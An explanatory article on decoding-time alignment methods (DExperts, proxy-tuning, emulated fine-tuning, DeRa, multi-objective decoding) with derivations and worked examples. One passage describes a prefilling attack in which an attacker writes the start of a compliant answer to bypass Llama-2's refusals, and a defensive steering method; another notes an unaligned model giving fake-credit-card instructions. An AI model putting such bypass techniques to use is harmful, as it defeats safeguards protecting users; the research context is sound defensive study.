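# Decoding-time realignment: steering a language model's output logits with expert and value models

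## How a model picks tokens and what alignment changes

Decoding-time realignment is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior while it generates text. At each step, the model scores every piece of text that could come next, and a sampling program picks one piece. Realignment methods change those scores before the program picks, using the scores of other trained models or a learned prediction of how good the finished text will be. They don't change the main model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

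The usual way to make a model helpful or harmless is to train it further, which takes a lot of data and computing. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that further training can overwrite what the model knew, and that outsiders cannot do it when a company keeps the weights private. Most of the methods described here are only partly "training-free", since somebody has to train the guide. They avoid training the big model, or retraining it every time somebody wants a different setting.

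### From scores to a token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results.

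Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the sampling program draws a token at random with those probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Because of the exponential, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, and most of decoding-time realignment relies on this effect.

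The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. These steps repeat until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it.

### What alignment training does

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, and without further training it continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had alignment training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

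Most of that change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones.

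Comparing answers is quicker than writing good ones, so the InstructGPT labelers also ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each response a number, called its reward, that was higher for the responses people preferred. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0 the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 1 the response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time. The trained reward model matches people's preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

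Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. To limit each update, the objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes any gain from moving the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow range around 1.

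Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate reward model and the sampling, and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using algebra that appears below. Lambert rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in quality, but it is much simpler to run, and leading models still use it. Preference training of either kind is now one of several stages. Labs also do a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

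### The objective and its solution

RLHF trains a model to maximise reward, but also penalises it for moving away from where it started. Without this penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and a model that can only write one text is of little use.

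Write x for the prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward and π_ref for the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the same responses, of the log of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The number β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it chase reward, including whatever the reward model gets wrong.

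This problem has an exact solution:

π_aligned(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The aligned model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The rescaling divides by the normaliser Z(x), which is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response y.

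The proof is mostly rearrangement, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_aligned). The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_aligned.

To see what β does, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the reference probabilities from the softmax example and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

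| Response | Reward | Reference | Aligned, β = 2 | Aligned, β = 1 | Aligned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

At β = 1 the rewards exactly cancel the differences between the reference model's probabilities, and at β = 0.5 they reverse its ranking of the responses. Alignment in this picture reweights the responses the reference model could already write, so a fourth response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero in every column, however high its reward.

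Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. This reading is useful because it separates choosing a target distribution from generating text from it. Training approximates the target by finding new weights, while decoding-time methods approximate it by changing how the original model generates. Either approach can fail because the target was bad or because the approximation was poor, and the two failures need different fixes.

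The formula describes the optimum over all possible distributions, which a real network only approximates after a finite training run. This caveat applies to everything derived from the formula.

### Reading a reward out of two models

Taking logs of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log [π_aligned(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so differences in reward between responses depend only on the log ratio, which is called the implicit reward. In the β = 1 column of the table, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.69, 0.31 and 1.31. The log of Z is 0.69, and adding it to each log ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

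This is the algebra behind DPO. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels when Rafailov and colleagues replace the rewards with the log ratios. The resulting training loss depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to the preferred and rejected responses.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to any fine-tuned model, however it was trained. By construction, such a model is the optimum for the reward defined by the log ratio of its probabilities to those of the original model. Any before-and-after pair of models can therefore supply a steering signal without a separate reward model. The signal can still be a bad one, since the implicit reward will favor padding if fine-tuning taught the model to pad its answers.

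### Why practical methods work one token at a time

In principle, the solution gives an aligned model without training one, by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and dividing by Z(x). But computing Z(x) exactly is impractical because it requires a probability and a reward for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses that are 100 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues note that even a decent estimate of Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

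So decoding-time methods apply the same kind of reweighting to the next token only. The sum then has 50,000 terms, which the models already compute at every step. Mitchell and colleagues do this and call it an approximation, because rescaling at each token differs from rescaling once over whole responses.

The implicit reward splits naturally into one term per token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log ratio between two models. An ordinary reward model is trained to score finished responses, so using it to choose individual tokens requires a way to work out what its score implies for a partial response.

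Reweighting single tokens is also easy. Because softmax exponentiates logits, adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result. Hinton (2002) studied models combined this way in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* and called the combination a product of experts. Averaging the models' probabilities is more familiar but gives very different results. For example, suppose one model again has logits 2, 1 and 0, and a second has logits −4, 1 and 1, which give the first token a probability of only 0.003. Averaging the probabilities leaves that token at 0.33. Adding the logits gives −2, 2 and 1, which lowers the token's probability to about 0.01.

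A token therefore gets a high probability in a product only if no model gives it a very low one. Hinton gave the example of experts on sentences, where one checks that the tenses agree and another that the adjectives are in the right order. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the same rule to steer a language model away from toxic text. It also subtracted the logits of a model trained on toxic comments, which is equivalent to dividing by that model's probabilities and raises the relative probability of tokens it rates as unlikely. Hinton warned that products are hard to sample from because the normaliser covers every possible piece of data, but this is much less of a problem when sampling one token at a time, since the normaliser then covers only the vocabulary.

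### Three views of what the mixing is for

The logits to add can come from existing models. To approximate a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without fine-tuning it, Mitchell and colleagues take the 70-billion base model's logits and add the difference between the logits of the 7-billion chat and base models. On this view, the alignment learned by a small model can be transferred to a large one, which supplies the knowledge.

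When there is a reward but no model trained on it, a value function can steer decoding. It predicts, from a partial response, the reward that the finished response will get, and the decoding program favours tokens or short continuations with higher predicted rewards. This method evaluates unfinished text directly, but it requires training a predictor and trusting it. Pan and colleagues group such methods with logit mixing as alignment during decoding, and note that methods in this group often need access to a model's internals, which many commercial systems don't offer.

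Someone who accepts all of the mathematics may still want the alignment in the weights. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) mix a reference model with an aligned one to preview how the model would behave at other values of β. Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory, so they suggest, as one option, using the mixture as a guide and then retraining only at the settings that look promising. Users then run a single model, with the usual decoding time and memory. Some of the post-training that Lambert describes in 2026 also ends with a single model, as several labs train separate specialist models and then train one final model to absorb them all.

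## Steering with the difference between two models

Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters costs far less than fine-tuning one with 70 billion. If training would change both models' logits in much the same way, a developer could train only the small one and add the change to the large model's logits during generation. The evidence for this assumption, on which the whole approach depends, is fairly good, even though large models are much better at predicting text. Some of the best evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

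### An expert and an anti-expert

The standard formula comes from DExperts, the 2021 method for steering text away from toxicity. Three models read the text so far. The base model produces logits z, an expert trained on text with the desired quality produces z⁺, and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite quality produces z⁻. The program then samples the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

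In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The strength α controls how much the ratio counts, and α = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. Small models predict text worse than large ones, but the expert and anti-expert make many of the same mistakes, which cancel in the ratio. Both can therefore be much smaller than the model they steer.

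Before adding the difference, Liu and colleagues keep only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the base model sum to 90%. They set every other logit to minus infinity, so steering can't bring those tokens back. They do this because models predict very unlikely tokens unreliably, and the formula can magnify the errors. Suppose the base model and the anti-expert both give a nonsense token a probability of 0.00001, and the expert gives it 0.001. The ratio is 100, an α of 2 squares it to 10,000, and the token's weight becomes 0.1 before rescaling. With tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in the vocabulary, a few errors like this at each step would ruin the text.

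To test the method, they fine-tuned an anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic, and an expert on 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. Using GPT-2 Large as the base model, they generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts. With large experts and α = 2, the figure fell to 12.8%. The text also became somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to a larger model, rose from 25.5 to 32.4.

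The non-toxic expert alone still produced toxic text for 46.4% of the prompts, so most of the improvement came from combining the models. Steering with only the anti-expert reduced the figure to 19.1% but doubled perplexity to 52.0. Adding the GPT-2 experts to the logits of GPT-3 Ada, a model they had no connection with, cut its figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters saw a smaller effect when they compared single continuations for 120 prompts. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Part of the gap between these ratings and the classifier results probably comes from the measure, since the classifier results count the worst of 25 continuations and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless.

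The method needed only about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method in the comparison. One pair of models can also steer in both directions. Liu and colleagues trained an expert on about 4,000 positive film reviews and an anti-expert on about as many negative ones. From neutral prompts, α = 3.2 made 94% of continuations positive, and α = −3.2 made only 4% positive.

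The two sets of logits can also come from one model run with different prompts, which avoids training separate models. *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis by Trache (2026), ran Llama 3.1 8B with three prompts: the normal one, one asking for careful and respectful language, and one asking for hostile language. The results were modest. At α = 2.2 the toxicity scores of the model's answers moved 12.65% closer to those of answers that users had accepted, but at α = 0.25 they moved further away.

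### Taking pretraining and fine-tuning from different models

DExperts steered one quality at a time, with models trained for the purpose. In their 2023 work on emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues used the same arithmetic for alignment as a whole, with ordinary chat models as the experts. They start from an identity. A tuned model's log-probabilities equal those of the original model plus whatever fine-tuning changed:

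log π_tuned = log π_base + (log π_tuned − log π_base)

They call the part in brackets the behavior delta. The identity only becomes useful when the two parts come from models of different sizes. Taking the first part from a model of size N and the delta from a pair of size M gives

log π_base^N + (log π_tuned^M − log π_base^M)

which softmax then turns into probabilities. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that is the same for every token, so this is the DExperts formula with α = 1. If N and M are the same, the base terms cancel and the result is just the tuned model.

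Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers below are invented, and each answer counts as one token.

| Next token | Small base | Small chat | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| London | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning taught the small model that the question asks for a place, so the ratio cuts the probability of the year. The ratio doesn't favor Paris over London, because the small model hasn't learned which is right. The large base model gives Paris nine times the probability of London but doesn't reliably answer with a place. Combining the ratio with the large model's probabilities gives the right answer, Paris, which neither small model would reliably produce.

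To find out what each stage of training contributes, Mitchell and colleagues varied the sizes of the base model and the delta separately. They used the Llama-1 (with its Vicuna chat versions), Llama-2 and Falcon families. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the largest base models had between 65 and 180 billion. In each family they compared the small chat model, the large chat model, a large base model with a small delta, and a small base model with a large delta. Each answered 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and 256 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". GPT-4 then checked the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user would be to find each one satisfactory.

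A larger base model mostly made answers more factual, while a delta from larger models mostly made them more helpful. On average, a large base model with a small model's delta got nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality that comes from switching to the large chat model. This supports the idea that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and that a small model can supply the behavior. But the gain in helpfulness from larger deltas is evidence against the strongest version of this idea, that fine-tuning teaches models of every size the same thing.

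The judging is the weak part of the experiment. When Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers on whether 100 answers contained any factual error, the two agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They then checked 30 of the disagreements carefully and found GPT-4 correct in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was the more accurate judge, but the sample is small. The check also covered only factual errors, while the finding about helpfulness depends on GPT-4's judgment of what would satisfy a user.

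They also tested a softer version of the DExperts filter, which switches off the large model's adjustment for tokens to which the small chat model assigns low probability. The filter's strictness made little difference. The mildest setting reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter ones raised them to about 0.35. Unlikely tokens seem to cause less trouble at α = 1 with a chat model in the mixture than they could at α = 2 with toxicity experts.

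### Which tokens the difference changes

At about the same time, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, arrived at the same formula with α = 1, which they call proxy-tuning. Their main tests steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base models with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. The formula can be written as z + (z⁺ − z⁻), which adds the effect of small-scale tuning to a large model, or as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which adds the benefit of larger pretraining to the small tuned model.

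The second reading helps explain when the method fails. With a chat model as the expert, the steered large models beat the expert in nearly every test. With a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in Python as the expert, they mostly did not. Given ten attempts per problem, the Python model alone solved 68.9% of one set of programming problems. Steering Llama-2 13B with it gave 65.7%, and steering the 70-billion-parameter model gave 70.7%. On a second set, the expert alone beat both combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialized in a field. The method therefore needs both an expert that has learned something useful and a large model that contributes something the expert lacks.

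On benchmarks, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, but it is harder to see from those scores where steering changes the text. Steering changed the base model's top choice for the next token at 13.5% of positions on math word problems and 24.6% on prompts designed to elicit hate speech, with open-ended questions in between. The changes were most common at the start of a response.

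Many of the words that steering affects are stylistic. On a set of misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most include "Here" and "Additionally", along with "common" in "is a common myth" and "provide" in "I cannot provide". Steering also affects reasoning. In the math answers, Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of each equation. Writing the left side, such as 16 − 3, requires working out what to calculate, while the right side requires only arithmetic. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. On a problem about selling duck eggs, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered only "$16", whereas the steered model worked through the eggs eaten and baked and reached the correct answer, $18.

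The difference can carry formatting and knowledge as well as style. When the expert had learned a dataset's unusual format, which puts four hash marks before the final answer, the steered models used it in more than 99.7% of responses. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on recent news articles, then used the difference between the trained and original versions to adjust GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about the news. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert alone scored only 37.2%.

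Liu and colleagues found that steering only the first few tokens, where most of the changes occur, had limited effect because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition once steering stopped.

### Transferring reasoning

Reasoning is a harder test than tone or format, because a model has to check its work at the right moment and the rest of the solution has to follow from the check. In the most thorough study, *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the change that reinforcement learning makes to a small model and added it to a larger one.

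They used the Qwen2.5 family, which has base models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. An existing project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had already trained each of them with reinforcement learning, starting directly from the base model. This gave Ouyang and colleagues matched pairs at every size, and also the model that steering was meant to imitate. They set α to 1, sampled 32 solutions to each problem, and reported the average percentage correct. The results for the 32-billion model were:

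| Test | Base model | With 1.5B pair | With 7B pair | With 14B pair | RL-trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

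On average, the 14-billion-parameter pair closed 84.8% of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained one, and the 7-billion-parameter pair closed 63.4%. Steering trailed RL training by the most on AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students. The base model's scores come from one response per problem, generated by always taking the most likely token, so the size of the gains is a little uncertain.

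These are impressive results for a model whose weights never changed. But the best ones need a guide almost half the size of the model it steers, and someone has to train that guide first. The 1.5-billion-parameter pair, which is small enough for the method to need little compute, closed only about 27% of the gap, based on the scores in the table. Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of this to a mismatch between the prompts they used and those used to train the small model.

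A pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models also raised the 70-billion version from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K and from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH500. However, the small model's training had included problems from both sources, and gains on the other four tests were between 1.2 and 4.4 points. A 7-billion pair raised a 14-billion model's average on programming from 62.1 to 66.5.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried to transfer a larger change with a smaller guide. Their 1.5-billion-parameter expert was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so it produces long solutions in which it backtracks and tries other approaches. They added the difference between this model and its earlier version to Qwen2.5-32B, which raised its average over six tests of mathematics, science and programming from 35.0 to 42.5. A 32-billion-parameter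 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 60.2, so steering closed 30% of the gap. That is close to the figure for the 1.5-billion pair in RAST, though the match may be a coincidence because the tests and training were different. Neither study provides evidence that a guide of this size can close most of the gap.

The combined model beat both the guide and the base model on all six tests, which would be hard to explain if the large model were just copying the small one. In one example from the study, the correct answer to a polynomial problem was 15. The guide's answer was 100 and the base model's was 55, while the combined model got 15 after several false starts.

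Zhang and colleagues found that the large model used words such as "Wait" much more often after steering. They also compared steering with a method that inserts "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop. That method produced longer answers, but they were generally less accurate than the steered ones, and the model often ended up repeating its conclusion. So the guide must supply more than extra words, such as information about when to reconsider. Even so, the steered model sometimes contradicted itself or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

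### Does a small model learn the same change as a large one?

One reason to expect transfer to work is that reinforcement learning changes few tokens. Ouyang and colleagues took solutions written by an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time, and the match rates for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were slightly higher.

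Three papers support this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a decoder that samples from a base model but uses the RL-trained version's top choice where that differs, which replaced about 4% of tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL's changes fall where the base model is most uncertain and promote tokens it already ranked near the top. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the differences are largest at the start of a response, much as they were with proxy-tuning.

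If the base model already ranks the right token near the top, a roughly correct adjustment to the logits is often enough to move that token from second place to first. This is probably the best explanation of how a much smaller model can be useful for steering.

The 95% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because most tokens in a solution are easy to predict from the ones before. A solution of 1,000 tokens would still contain about 50 disagreements, any of which could change the rest of the solution. The figure also compares a model with its own trained version, whereas transfer requires training to change the small and large models in similar ways.

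Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Proxy OPD*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They then measured how much training had changed each model's log-probability for every token in 2,048 responses, which the larger model had written before this training. Within a typical response, the correlation between the two models' changes was 0.64. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the changes, was 0.32. The two models probably agree on the few tokens that training changed a lot, and much less on the rest. That fits the idea that a few tokens matter most, but the changes are far from identical.

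The similarity also seems to predict how well steering works. Ouyang and colleagues compared logit differences from model pairs of different sizes and found that steering recovered more of the benefit of training when the differences pointed in more similar directions. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models recovered 83.9% of the benefit for a 14-billion model but only 63.4% for a 32-billion one. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which differences are useful and whether they carry over between models with different abilities.

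### Why subtract the anti-expert

It would be simpler to skip the subtraction and pull the large model toward the small expert. Fu and colleagues show what goes wrong. For any token, the gap between the small expert and the large base model splits into two parts:

log(small expert / large base) = log(small expert / small base) + log(small base / large base)

The first part is what training changed. The second is the difference between the two models before any training, and following it makes the large model more like a small one. In their test, the left-hand side correlated at 0.47 with the change training made to the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.64 for the first part alone.

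Training a model to imitate a weaker expert can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 fell to about 50% after training to imitate a 1.5-billion-parameter expert that scored 51.3%. Training it instead on the difference between that expert and the expert's earlier version raised its score to 63.1%. Both experiments changed the model's weights, so they don't directly test decoding-time steering. They do show that a stronger model can learn from a weaker one, provided that it learns only what changed between the weaker model's two versions.

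One of the more discouraging safety results comes from *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025). It used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to steer Llama-2 13B Chat toward refusing harmful requests even when an attacker has already written the first words of a compliant answer. At low strengths the attack still worked, and at high strengths the model became much worse at ordinary math problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in ability between the two models. Their formula, taken from an earlier method that used experts of the same size, adds to the large model's probabilities α times the difference between the small expert's probabilities and the large model's own. At α = 1 it gives the small expert's probabilities. Unlike the DExperts formula, it doesn't subtract an untrained version of the small model, so the result is little evidence about how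 well DExperts works. Proxy-tuning, which uses the DExperts formula, cut Llama-2 70B's share of toxic responses to hateful prompts from 67% to zero while its math scores improved. None of these studies compares the two formulas against the attack that Wang and colleagues used.

Their own method changes the rule according to how often the two models agree. When agreement is high, which suggests a harmless request, the program mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, and uses the large model's choices if its top tokens are not in that set. When agreement drops, the program can also choose tokens that only the small model ranks highly, such as the start of a refusal.

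Subtraction doesn't determine how strong the signal should be. The log ratio between the small models reflects the reward divided by β, and Feng and colleagues point out that neither number can be determined from the two models alone. For the same reward, training with a smaller β produces larger differences. Setting α to 1 therefore copies the small model's trade-off between reward and staying close to the original, whether or not it suits the larger model.

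## Choosing the strength and mix of alignment after training

Whoever runs the decoding program can change the strength of a steering signal after training. The program multiplies the logit difference by a number, which can be set differently for each user or prompt. So a developer could train one model for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, and choose the strengths and trade-offs later.

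The main advantage of mixing logits at decoding time is that it can serve the many different trade-offs people may want. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that there are usually only a few objectives, but users can weigh them in unlimited ways. With weights in steps of 0.1, three objectives allow 66 mixes and five allow 1,001. Retraining for every mix would take that many training runs, while mixing logits takes one per objective, so adding an objective later takes one more run. Users can also compare results before choosing a mix, whereas a developer who trains for a single trade-off has to guess what they will want.

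Mathematically, if training reaches its optimum exactly, the trained models and the reference model are enough to construct the optimum for every other strength and mix, without using the reward functions again. The experiments below suggest that choosing the settings is the harder problem.

### Every strength from one aligned model

Choosing β normally means training several models with different values and comparing them. In their 2024 paper on decoding-time realignment (DeRa), Liu and colleagues show that one aligned model is enough. They start from the optimum for training with a penalty of β:

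π_aligned(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Suppose a developer wants the model that training with β/λ would have produced. Dividing the reward by β/λ is the same as multiplying it by λ/β, so the reward term becomes exp(r/β) raised to the power λ:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [exp(r(x, y) / β)]^λ

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reward is still in this formula, but rearranging the first equation gives exp(r/β) = Z(x) · π_aligned / π_ref. After substitution, the factor Z(x)^λ is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it:

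π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_aligned(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^λ = π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y | x)^λ

This product of powers is a geometric mixture, so the optimal models for all values of β are geometric mixtures of the same two models and differ only in the exponent λ.

We can check this with the earlier table of three responses. If the β = 1 column is the aligned model, each response has a probability of 0.33 under that model. With λ = 0.5, multiplying the square roots of the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which is the β = 2 column. Setting λ to 2 gives the β = 0.5 column.

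All of this concerns whole responses. To generate text, Liu and colleagues apply the same mixture to each token and rescale every time, which is an approximation. Taking logs turns the powers into multiplication, so the program samples each token from

softmax(λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits)

At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, which corresponds to an infinite penalty, and at λ = 1 it is the aligned model. λ can also go above 1. For example, a λ of 2 imitates training with half the original β. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mixture to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

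This example applies the formula to a vocabulary of three tokens, with reference logits of 2, 1 and 0 and aligned logits of 0, 1 and 2.

| λ | Mixed logits | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −2, 1, 4 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Alignment lowered A's logit by 2 and raised C's by 2. Each increase of 1 in λ repeats that change, multiplying the odds of C against A by e⁴, or about 55. B's logit is 1 in every row, but its probability rises to 0.33 and then falls to 0.05 because it also depends on the other two logits. At λ = 2, combining the models' probabilities in the same way instead of their logits would give A a probability of about −0.49, so going beyond the aligned model only makes sense with logits.

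Liu and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7b, an open chat model whose developers published both the supervised fine-tuned and DPO versions. They asked the model how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, and at λ = 1 it advised against it and warned of the legal consequences. At λ = 1/6 it said that it didn't condone crime but still offered a general overview, so in this example a little alignment changed the tone of the answer before the substance.

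The best strength depends on the task. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, Zephyr scored about as high as it could at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest the lower setting for uses that involve math, since alignment training tends to make models worse at it. For summaries of Reddit posts, a judge model preferred those written with λ above 1, which suggests that the original β of 0.1 had kept the model too close to its reference. However, very high settings made the text incoherent.

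### Mixing several objectives

The same algebra handles more than one reward. Suppose a developer has trained several models from one reference model with the same β, the first on reward r₁, the second on r₂ and so on. A user wants the model that training on the weighted total w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … would have produced. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each reward again turns into a ratio between two models:

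π_new ∝ π_ref · (π₁ / π_ref)^w₁ · (π₂ / π_ref)^w₂ · …

When the powers of π_ref are combined, its exponent is 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + …). Liu and colleagues give this general version, which lets the weights have any sum. The sum controls the overall strength of alignment, and the proportions control the mix. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an even mix at normal strength, while weights of 1 and 1 give the same mix with half the effective β.

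Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), requires the weights to sum to 1. The exponent of π_ref is then zero, so the reference model drops out and the rule for each token is

softmax(w₁ · logits₁ + w₂ · logits₂ + …)

In their experiments, the program picks the most probable token under this rule instead of sampling. They also derive rules for models trained with a penalty other than the usual KL divergence. For example, if the penalty is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, the program should use a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities.

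Combining models by adding their logits favors compromises between them. In an invented example, a borderline request has three possible first tokens, which lead to a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. A model trained for helpfulness gives them logits of 3, 2 and 0, and a model trained for harmlessness gives them 0, 2 and 3. Each model alone gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.26. With equal weights, the combined logits are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the cautious answer is the most likely, at 0.45. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the full answer is the most likely, at 0.54, and the refusal falls to 0.09. Averaging the two models' probabilities equally, instead of their logits, would keep the cautious answer at 0.26, making it less likely than either of the others.

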